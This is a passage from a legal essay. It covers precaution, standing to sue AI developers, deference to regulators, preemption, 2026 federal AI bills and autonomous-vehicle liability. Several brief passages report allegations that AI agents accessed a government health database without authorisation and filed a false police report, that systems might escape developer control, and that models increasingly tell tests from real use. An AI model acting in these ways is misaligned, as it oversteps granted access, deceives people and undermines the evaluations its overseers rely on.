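The EU legislature responded slowly. In 2021 the European Commission concluded that the old rules did not suit some of the new techniques, and in July 2023 it proposed a separate regulation. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2025, leaving the formal votes for 2026. Under that text, plants are exempt from most GMO rules if their edits are limited and could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Other edited plants remain subject to the rules. Herbicide-tolerant plants do not qualify for this exemption, so the French groups would keep part of what they had sought.

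This supports the argument that a court can reasonably err on the side of caution when the losing side is an organised industry, because such an industry can get a ruling corrected. But even a provisional agreement took more than seven years. In the meantime, farmers and consumers went without any benefits of the blocked crops, and they were no better organised than the victims of leaded petrol.

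### Lead in petrol and benzene at work

The main American judgment on acting before harm is proved concerned leaded petrol. The US Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. It could show that lead is poisonous, that much of the lead in city air came from cars and that many people had high levels of lead in their blood, but not that exhaust fumes alone had made any particular person ill. Makers of lead additives argued that "will" required proof of actual harm.

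In *Ethyl Corp v EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a person can be in danger without ever being hurt, so a statute about danger must allow the agency to act on risk. He also held that the graver the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify action. Congress amended the Act in 1977 to endorse this approach. As Americans burned less leaded petrol, the average level of lead in their blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, a larger drop than many scientists had expected.

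The Supreme Court was less willing to accept precaution in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical in petrol and many industrial processes that causes leukaemia at high doses. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had cut the permitted level in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, though it had little evidence about exposures below ten. It relied on a general policy that no level of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless proven otherwise, so employers had to reduce exposure as far as feasible.

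Justice Stevens and three other justices held that OSHA had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk before it could set a new limit. They set aside the new limit, and a fifth justice agreed on a different ground. Stevens reasoned that a "safe" workplace need not be free of risk, since people call driving a car safe enough. He suggested that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a glass of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, while a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. He did not require scientific certainty, and he let the agency err on the side of protection when it estimated the risk. In dissent, Justice Marshall objected that this placed the burden of medical uncertainty on workers. OSHA did more research and adopted the same limit in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

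The two rulings are more consistent than their outcomes suggest. The EPA had studied the danger from lead and made a finding about it, while OSHA had tried to rely on a presumption instead of a finding. Together, the rulings allow an agency to act without proof of harm if it has evidence of a substantial risk. They also show how much depends on who bears the uncertainty, which fell on American benzene workers for nine years.

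### Risks on every side

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, is the most influential critic of the precautionary principle. *Laws of Fear* (2005) accepts the weak form but argues that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that blocks nuclear power because of possible accidents may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people too. A ban on an edited crop avoids an unknown ecological risk but may mean more pesticide or a lost harvest. If anyone who proposes a risky step has to prove it safe, a regulator who proposes a ban has to prove the ban safe as well. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one set of risks, usually the new and vivid ones, and ignore the rest.

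This is a strong objection to precaution as a general rule. One reply, which Sunstein partly accepts, is to limit precaution to irreversible catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) proposes choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about the extra gains they would give up, and face an outcome they cannot accept. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends a related idea. It can be worth giving something up to delay a step that cannot be undone, much as an investor pays for an option, because people may learn more in the meantime.

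For advanced AI, two of Gardiner's conditions plausibly hold, since forecasters disagree widely and some possible outcomes are unacceptable. The condition that the gains from going ahead matter little is harder to meet, because people who expect AI to cure major diseases will not accept it. Delay may also carry catastrophic risks, for example if a careless rival takes the lead, and patients who die while a cure is delayed are lost for good. Still, unlike extinction, a pause leaves most choices open. That is a good argument for delay if the pause is short and most leading developers would observe it, but a much weaker one if only one firm stops.

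### Suing before the disaster

Regulators can act on a risk because a statute gives them the power. A private person who fears an AI disaster needs a court to issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, and American federal courts will hear the case only if the person has standing. To have standing, the person must show an injury that is concrete, personal, and either present or imminent. The defendant's conduct must be the cause of the injury, and the injunction must be likely to prevent or remedy it.

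In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer in Hawaii, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company had put safety measures in place. OpenAI had itself called for these measures, Hunt wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The judge dismissed the case that September. The order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), points out that the complaint said jobs "could" disappear and AI "may" misuse Hawaiian culture, while Supreme Court precedent requires a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". The judge also reasoned that Hunt faced the same danger as everyone else in Hawaii, that expertise in AI safety did not make it personal, and that an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to offer similar systems there. The judge allowed Hunt to revise four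 of the five claims and did not decide whether the subject was a political question that courts must leave alone.

The requirement of a personal injury is hard to apply to catastrophes, because a harm that threatens everyone equally is not special to anyone. But the Supreme Court accepts that a concrete injury counts even when very many people share it. Extinction would be a concrete injury, so a claimant's main difficulty will be showing that it is imminent.

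Courts also require a dispute to be ripe, so they refuse cases that depend on future events that may never happen. They consider whether the issue is ready for decision and how much the claimant would suffer by waiting. A suit about a model that nobody has trained yet is weak on the first point, because no one can test the model, but very strong on the second, because after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court left to hear the case.

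A claimant who gets past these obstacles still has to justify the order. English judges have long granted injunctions against threatened harm, but on strict conditions. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer feared that liquid from a neighbour's heap of chemical waste would reach the river and ruin the water his mill used. The judge refused an order, holding that the claimant had to prove imminent danger and very substantial damage. He added that chemists might find a way to make the liquid harmless before it reached the river. In American federal courts, a claimant who wants an order before trial has to show that irreparable harm is likely. In *Winter v NRDC* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility is not enough.

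Claimants sometimes win before anyone has been hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site and dig up everything buried there, although the state's environmental agency had given the site permits. The site lay above an abandoned coal mine, and experts testified that the ground would probably sink and let the chemicals escape. It was already well known that ground above abandoned mines can sink, whereas forecasts about AI have no such record behind them.

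Law360 asked lawyers in September 2026 whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster, and the headline of *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* summarised their answer as "not so fast". By then, claimants had begun to look for ways around these obstacles, mainly in state courts, where federal standing rules do not apply.

Florida, for example, sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction (News Service of Florida, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). It would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). A state enforcing its own consumer law does not usually have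 to show that it has suffered a personal injury. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026), but that pause ended on 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values, and California has asked a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models.

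On 12 November, four nonprofit groups went further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a San Francisco state court under California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), they want the court to forbid any system more capable than the companies' best on that date, and any AI that directs research into more capable AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. The groups also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, which a court can order stopped.

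The suit avoids some of Hunt's mistakes. It names five leading developers, which weakens the argument that competitors would simply carry on, though developers abroad would still be free to do so. The nonprofits also allege harm that has already happened. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

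The groups say they were injured because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A private claimant under this Californian law must have lost money or property, and in 2023 the state's supreme court held that staff time an organisation spends countering an unlawful practice can count. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024, so the same groups would probably have lacked standing in federal court. Even if they have standing, they must prove that developing a more capable model is unlawful. Hetzscholdt thinks they have good evidence of real safety problems but a much harder case for this particular order, because showing that AI is dangerous does not show that the law lets a court halt a whole field of technology. Hetzscholdt also objects that the complaint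 tends to treat a developer's incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it.

### A judge, a training run and two forecasts

Suppose a similar case reaches a judge when a developer is about to start a training run. The run will take months and a trial may take years, so only an order before trial would make a difference. Courts normally require a private claimant who gets such an order to post security for the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. No nonprofit could cover the cost of stopping a leading AI company, but courts commonly excuse states from posting security.

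Suppose also that a halt would cost $10 billion and a catastrophe $10 trillion. A judge who compares expected losses should stop the run if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, because 0.1% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. The claimants' expert puts the chance at 5% and the developer's expert at 0.01%, so the decision depends on whom the judge believes. If rivals would soon train a similar model anyway and a halt removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 1%.

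This calculation stops being useful when the possible loss has no limit. If a judge treats extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies an order, however weak the evidence. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They lost in the Hawaiian federal court that later heard Hunt's case, and an appeals court held in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. A judge who weighs catastrophes therefore needs some minimum standard of evidence, such as the significant risk that Stevens required for benzene.

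Eric Johnson, a law professor, studied the collider litigation in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) and suggested that judges who cannot assess the physics can still assess the experts, by asking whether they have a stake in the result and whether earlier assurances of safety had to be revised. The same approach would help with AI, where many of the best-informed people work for the defendants. It would also make a judge take notice when people warn against their own financial interest. The nonprofits quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. But that figure covers the whole future of the technology, and the judge needs to know how much one training run adds to the danger. The developer's test results for its latest models would be much better evidence of that.

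The developer holds those results, and that is a good reason to apply a limited form of the strong precautionary principle. A court could require the developer to produce its evidence of safety, and count any refusal against it, without presuming that every new model is dangerous. A judge with a pro-innovation default would leave the burden on the claimants and let the run go ahead. A judge who practised regulatory deference would ask whether an agency had approved the run, but in the United States there may be no approval to defer to.

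The judge could also order something less than a halt. Suppose the run may go ahead if independent testers examine the model at set stages and can stop the run. If this costs $100 million and halves the risk, the threshold falls to 0.002%. That is below even the developer's own estimate, so the judge no longer has to decide which expert is right. Florida's request for independent guardrails is closer to this than the nonprofits' request for a freeze. The value of such an order depends on the testers finding the danger, which is getting harder as models get better at distinguishing tests from real use.

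## Deferring to a regulator

The judge asked to halt a training run had no agency approval to consider. When a regulator has made a decision, a judge can defer to it in any of three ways, which people often run together:

- accepting an agency's reading of an unclear statute
- treating compliance with a regulation as proof of reasonable care
- holding that federal regulation displaces injury claims under state law, which is preemption

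The houseboat shows how these forms of deference differ. Suppose a statute lets the harbour authority inspect "vessels", and the authority decides that houseboats are vessels. A judge who accepts that reading defers on the meaning of a word, and nobody's injury claim changes. Now suppose the houseboat passes its inspection, then sinks and wrecks the neighbour's jetty. If passing proves that the owner took care, the neighbour can sue for negligence but will lose. If the inspection scheme preempts injury claims, the neighbour cannot sue at all, even with proof that the owner ignored a leak.

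### Who decides what a statute means

For forty years American federal courts followed *Chevron v NRDC* (1984), which held that if a statute is silent or ambiguous, judges must accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administers it, even if they would have chosen another. The case concerned the permits that firms in areas with dirty air needed to build or modify a major "stationary source" of pollution. The EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a firm could replace a boiler without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise. Environmental groups argued that each piece of equipment was a source. The Supreme Court upheld the agency by six votes to none. Justice Stevens wrote that judges are not experts, and that agencies at least answer to an elected president.

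*Chevron* required judges to defer to regulators by default once the ordinary sources gave no answer. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, examined more than 1,500 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 77% of the time when judges applied *Chevron*, 56% when judges gave the agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved, and 39% when they gave it none. The gap probably overstates the rule's effect, because judges tended to apply *Chevron* to formal regulations adopted after public consultation, which may have been easier to defend.

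The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v Raimondo* (2024). Herring firms had objected to a rule that made them pay up to about $710 a day for observers on their boats. The statute allowed observers but left open who should pay for them on these boats. Chief Justice Roberts held that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 tells them to decide all questions of law. They may still learn from an agency's view, and they must respect any discretion that Congress has given it.

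In Roberts's view, even an unclear statute has one best meaning, which in effect denies that the legal sources run out. Few readers of *Zeran* will find that convincing. When two readings are about equally good, the judge's own leaning has, since 2024, decided between them more often than the agency's.

*Loper Bright* did not end courts' deference to agencies' technical judgements. In *Baltimore Gas v NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste storage, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Forecasts of what an AI model might do would fit that description well.

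EU courts have long drawn a similar line. They decide for themselves what EU law means, but they set aside an authority's complex technical assessment only for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear excess of discretion. In return, they require the authority to follow careful procedure. The leading case, from 1991, concerned a Japanese electron microscope that the Technical University of Munich wanted to import duty-free. The European Commission refused because its experts thought a European microscope was equivalent. The Court of Justice could check the experts' qualifications without knowing much about microscopes, and it declared the refusal invalid partly because nothing showed that they knew enough about the chemistry, biology and geography for which the university needed the instrument.

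### Obeying the rules as proof of care

In most American states, breaking a safety rule is strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, but obeying one is usually only evidence of care, which a jury may reject. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of case law courts often follow, takes the view that a firm that complied can still be liable for careless conduct or a defective product if a reasonable firm would have done more.

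Most safety regulations are minimums that agencies write for typical cases. An agency may have relied on information from the industry and may not have reviewed the rule for years. A court ordered the waste site at Wilsonville to close even though it had state permits.

Some courts make an exception and treat compliance as enough to avoid liability when the regulator considered the very risk that caused the injury and the firm had no reason to know more. A few legislatures have gone further. From 1995 Michigan barred most suits over drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, unless the maker had misled or bribed the agency, but it repealed the law in 2023. AI developers would struggle to use the courts' exception, since they usually know far more about their models than any official does. A full defence would reward a developer for keeping quiet about a danger that the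 regulator had missed.

### When federal rules displace the claim

Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the US Constitution. Congress can expressly displace state injury claims, or a court can infer that a claim conflicts with what Congress or an agency was trying to do.

In *Geier v American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier had driven her 1987 Honda into a tree while wearing her seat belt. She claimed that the car's design was defective because it had no airbag. Federal rules at the time deliberately let carmakers choose among several devices and phase them in, partly because officials feared that the public would turn against compulsory airbags. The statute also provided that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability at common law. Five justices still held that the federal rules implicitly preempted Geier's claim, because a jury verdict requiring airbags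 would have frustrated the plan for a mixture of devices. They gave some weight to the transport department's own account of its aims. That deference seems to have decided the case, since one clause of the statute supported preemption, another opposed it, and four justices would have let the claim proceed.

*Riegel v Medtronic* (2008) had firmer support in the statute's text. A catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery when his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Congress had forbidden states to impose any requirement on medical devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Eight justices held that a jury verdict imposes a requirement, so the claim failed. The FDA had approved the catheter after its full safety review, which averaged about 1,200 hours per device. Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v Lohr*, the Court had allowed a claim over part of a pacemaker that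 the FDA had cleared because it resembled older devices. That review averaged 20 hours and did not examine safety in the same way.

In *Wyeth v Levine* (2009) the US Supreme Court ruled against the drug company. Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The FDA had approved the label, which warned of the danger but did not forbid that method. Six justices upheld her award because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, and there was no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change. Justice Stevens noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits bring unknown dangers to light. The FDA had recently announced that its approval of a label preempted such suits, but the Court gave that opinion no weight.

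These three rulings are reasonably consistent. Claims failed where an agency had considered the question the jury would have reopened, and survived where the firm could have been safer without breaking a federal rule.

*Silkwood v Kerr-McGee* (1984) is harder to fit in. Karen Silkwood worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma and was contaminated with plutonium shortly before she died in a car crash in 1974. A jury awarded her estate $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. A year before it decided *Silkwood*, the Supreme Court had held that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so Oklahoma could not have passed a safety rule for the plant. Five justices nonetheless held that federal law did not preempt the punitive award. Justice White acknowledged the tension in letting a state punish what it could not regulate, but he concluded from a statute about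 insurance that Congress had intended to tolerate it.

### The nuclear bargain

That statute was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would then cover only about $60 million per nuclear accident, and companies would not build reactors with so little coverage. Congress made reactor operators buy the available insurance, promised up to $500 million of public money on top, and capped everyone's combined liability for an accident at the total, $560 million. White treated the Act as proof that injury claims survived, because Congress would hardly have capped damages if it had thought victims could not claim any.

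Later amendments replaced most of the public money with a pool funded by reactor operators. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. After a serious accident, operators also give up the defence that they took reasonable care. If damages exceed that total, victims depend on Congress's promise to consider what else to do. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

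Victims get guaranteed money without having to prove carelessness, and in exchange operators have their losses capped. Some people suggest the same deal for AI, where a developer could easily be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages a court would award) after a catastrophe. The pool is the most attractive part, because it gives each operator a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety.

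The weak point of Price-Anderson is its cap on liability. Japan's government has put the total cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Victims left unpaid because of a cap subsidise the industry, much as Horwitz thought injured workers subsidised the railways. Price-Anderson also operates alongside a licensing agency that can shut a reactor down. A cap for AI developers without such an agency would be much worse for the public.

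### How far expertise reaches

The best reason to defer is that an agency considers more of a product's effects than a court does. A jury in a catheter case sees one injured patient, while the FDA must also consider the patients the device will save. Agencies can also hire specialists. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that only the federal government could build enough of this expertise for AI, and that it should start now because doing so takes years.

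The industry's favourite argument is uniformity. Obernolte, the Republican co-sponsor of two federal proposals, wants a national standard that avoids a patchwork of state rules, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Uniformity is a good argument against fifty sets of design rules, since developers don't want to train fifty versions of a model. It is a weaker argument against injury claims, because a developer that has to pay damages can still decide how to prevent the next accident.

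However, regulators can come to share the views of the firms they oversee, and they depend on those firms for information. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. A court that treated the certificate as enough would largely have been deferring to Boeing. Regulations also go out of date, and an AI model's abilities can change within weeks of release as people connect it to new tools.

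A regulator's expertise also justifies less deference than its defenders usually claim. An agency that approves a device has decided that its benefits outweigh its risks, but not necessarily that injured patients should pay for their own injuries. Baron Bramwell argued that those who gain from a railway can afford to compensate those it harms, and his argument applies here too. So a court can accept the FDA's view that a catheter should be on the market and still let Riegel claim damages, unless Congress has ruled that out.

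### When no agency has approved anything

The industries in these cases all had a regulator that had made a decision about the product or the plant, which advanced AI in the United States mostly lacks. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock describes this as improvised, using powers not designed for AI.

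California, New York and Illinois have laws requiring developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Bullock points out that a company can comply with California's law by publishing a document that addresses each requirement but gives readers very little information, and cites xAI's framework as an example. Such compliance should count for almost nothing as evidence of care.

Suppose an AI model helps criminals shut down a hospital network and patients die. The developer has published its safety framework and taken part in a voluntary federal review, and it argues that federal regulators could have restricted the model but chose not to. The closest precedent is *Sprietsma v Mercury Marine* (2002), in which a woman was killed by a motorboat's propeller after the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them. The Supreme Court unanimously held that her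 husband could still sue, because an agency can decline to regulate without barring others from doing so. *Lohr* suggests that the voluntary review wouldn't block claims either, unless the reviewers had really examined the risk that killed the patients.

There would also be no federal interpretation of an AI statute to accept. A judge inclined to defer would have to fall back on ordinary negligence law or treat the government's silence as permission, which would amount to a pro-innovation default.

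### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June, two members of Congress, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and pay for licensed outside auditors. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

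Bullock expects courts to read that phrase by its practical effect, so that it would cover some deployment laws that developers could obey only by changing how they train models. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that on 16 June more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption.

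Injury claims would survive this draft, because its preemption section expressly preserves every remedy under state common law. Trahan's office confirms this intention in its *Section-by-Section Summary*. The wording matters, because a Senate Commerce Committee paper on an earlier proposal warned that a ban on states "regulating" AI would also reach common-law and product liability claims. The clause may not protect every claim, since under *Geier* a developer could still argue that a particular verdict conflicts with another part of the Act. That argument looks weak here, because the draft requires disclosure and audits but leaves the design of models to developers.

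In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption would be permanent, without the first bill's three-year limit, but would cover only disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill targets the safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office later announced that the change had won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the first version.

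However, the bill no longer contains the sentence protecting common-law remedies, and it would bar states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that puts new substantive obligations on developers in those three areas. In *Riegel* the Supreme Court held that a state's "requirements" normally include its common-law duties. But a separate clause in the bill preserves generally applicable requirements that do not target AI developers. Negligence and product liability apply to everyone, so most injury claims should survive. Claims that a developer should have warned the public about a catastrophic risk or hired an outside auditor are in more doubt, because a defendant could argue that these are new duties in a preempted area. Restoring the June draft's sentence on common-law remedies would settle the matter.

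Both texts do shield licensed auditors from most claims. If a catastrophic risk of a model an auditor had assessed came about, the auditor would be immune from any claim for loss, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A company ruined by a billion-dollar cyberattack therefore could not sue the auditor. Victims who could sue would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an auditor that followed the agency's rules could not be guilty of it. That last rule is the full compliance defence that most courts have refused to create.

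The developer would remain liable, but the audit would help its defence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a real chance of disaster. Its favourable report would be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, but would leave open Bramwell's question of who should pay.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. They could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what "imminent" means but would review the secretary's forecast lightly. Bullock noted that the June draft gave the agency no clear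 power to make a developer fix problems an auditor found, and doubted that today's courts would let the agency infer one from its general power to make rules.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have been negotiating a different bill. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary could ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Despite its name, the duty may not be one that victims can enforce. State courts often use the breach of a federal safety duty as evidence of negligence, so the bill could help claimants a great deal. But its override of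 state AI laws could instead bar their claims. The effect on claimants will be unclear until the senators publish a text.

| Proposal | Stage | State law it would displace | Injury claims against developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | Laws aimed at AI development, for three years | Survive, in express words |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Mostly survive; claims over missing warnings or audits are uncertain |
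| Senate duty of care | No text by mid-September; talks stalled | State AI laws, scope unclear | Unknown |
| House Democrat's draft | Floated in October | Not yet clear | Survive, and become easier to bring |

Only the last of these, reported in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, is mainly meant to help people harmed by AI sue developers for damages. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risks.

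None of the four is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and no later action as of early September. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of that month, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz expected no committee vote before the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Until a bill passes, claims against AI developers go ahead under state law, and developers have no federal approval to rely on.

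## Automated vehicles in court and in legislation

Cars, unlike AI models, have had safety regulators, licensing and compulsory insurance for decades, but those rules were written for human drivers. Police fine drivers, and courts hearing collision claims ask whether a driver took reasonable care. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. Similarly, someone injured by a driverless car can show that it drove badly but cannot sue it, because it is not a legal person, and the engineers who wrote its software may have taken reasonable care.

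The size of the legal gap depends on how much of the driving the car does. The engineering body SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout, so the law on careless driving still applies. At Level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo taxi, needs no driver within a defined area.

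### One crash, four analogies

*Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* predicts that courts will fill the legal gap by analogy. It notes that others have compared automated vehicles to lifts, autopilots and human beings, among other things, but argues that the horse is a better comparison, because a horse also perceives its surroundings and can do something dangerous when it misreads them.

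Suppose a driverless taxi mistakes a cyclist's flapping cape for a plastic bag and hits her. An attentive human driver would have braked in time. The company had tested its software thoroughly and had never seen this error.

Under the old common law rule, a horse's owner pays if he handled it carelessly or knew that particular horse had a dangerous habit. If the court treats the taxi like a horse, the cyclist bears the loss, because the company was careful and knew of no such habit. If the court treats the taxi like an employee, the company pays for any careless driving on the job, however well it trained the driver. The court then compares the taxi's driving with that of a reasonable person, and the cyclist wins.

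The horse analogy leads to a different result after that crash. An owner who learns that one horse kicks learns little about his others, but every taxi in the fleet runs the same software. Once the company knows of the error, the horse rule makes it strictly liable if any of its taxis hits another cyclist in the same way. The two analogies therefore differ mainly over the first accident of each kind. This difference is modest on the roads, but it would be decisive for a technology whose first accident might be a catastrophe.

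The lift analogy suits passengers, who control nothing and can expect whoever runs the machine to answer for it. It is less useful for a cyclist outside the vehicle. Carmakers like the autopilot analogy because it puts the loss on the human who should have been watching. It is also the weakest of the four, because an airline pilot has long training and often some minutes to react, while a motorist may have two seconds. Graham warned of this defect, where a similarity of form hides a difference in use.

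### Settlements without precedents

American courts have had few chances to decide who is liable when an automated vehicle causes harm. In 2018 a motorcyclist sued General Motors, alleging that one of its test cars had itself driven negligently in San Francisco, and the company settled within months. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that Uber disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Uber settled with her family within two weeks. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who according to police was streaming a television show. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

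Courts have also often dismissed suits over Tesla crashes, or the company has settled them (Fortune, 2025). Tesla won the first trial over a death that claimants blamed on Autopilot, its Level 2 driver-assistance system (Nayak, 2023). It argued that the driver had been drinking and that nobody could tell whether Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect by nine votes to three (Carrier Management, 2023). A jury's verdict on the facts does not bind later courts, so the win did little to settle liability for other crashes.

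### Benavides v Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had pressed the accelerator, which took the car from the system's 45 mph limit to 62 mph, and then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

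McGee admitted that he had not been looking, and Tesla argued that he was the only real cause of the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom, sets out the evidence against that view. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it never sounded an alert about them or used its emergency brakes. Tesla's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on on roads like Card Sound Road. In three months McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", which the system imposes on inattentive drivers. He often evaded them by pulling over, putting the car in Park and starting again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use.

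Bloom threw out the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but sent the design and warning claims to a jury. In Florida, a plaintiff can show that a design is defective by the usual comparison with a safer alternative, or by showing that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Bloom also held that an injury can have several legal causes, so McGee's fault did not rule out Tesla's liability. The driver's duty was clear, and Florida's product law already covered a feature that encourages drivers to neglect it, so Bloom did not need an analogy or a default.

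In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) calls the verdict a major vindication of the theory that Autopilot was defective. Compensatory damages were about $129 million. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that. McGee had already settled separately. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

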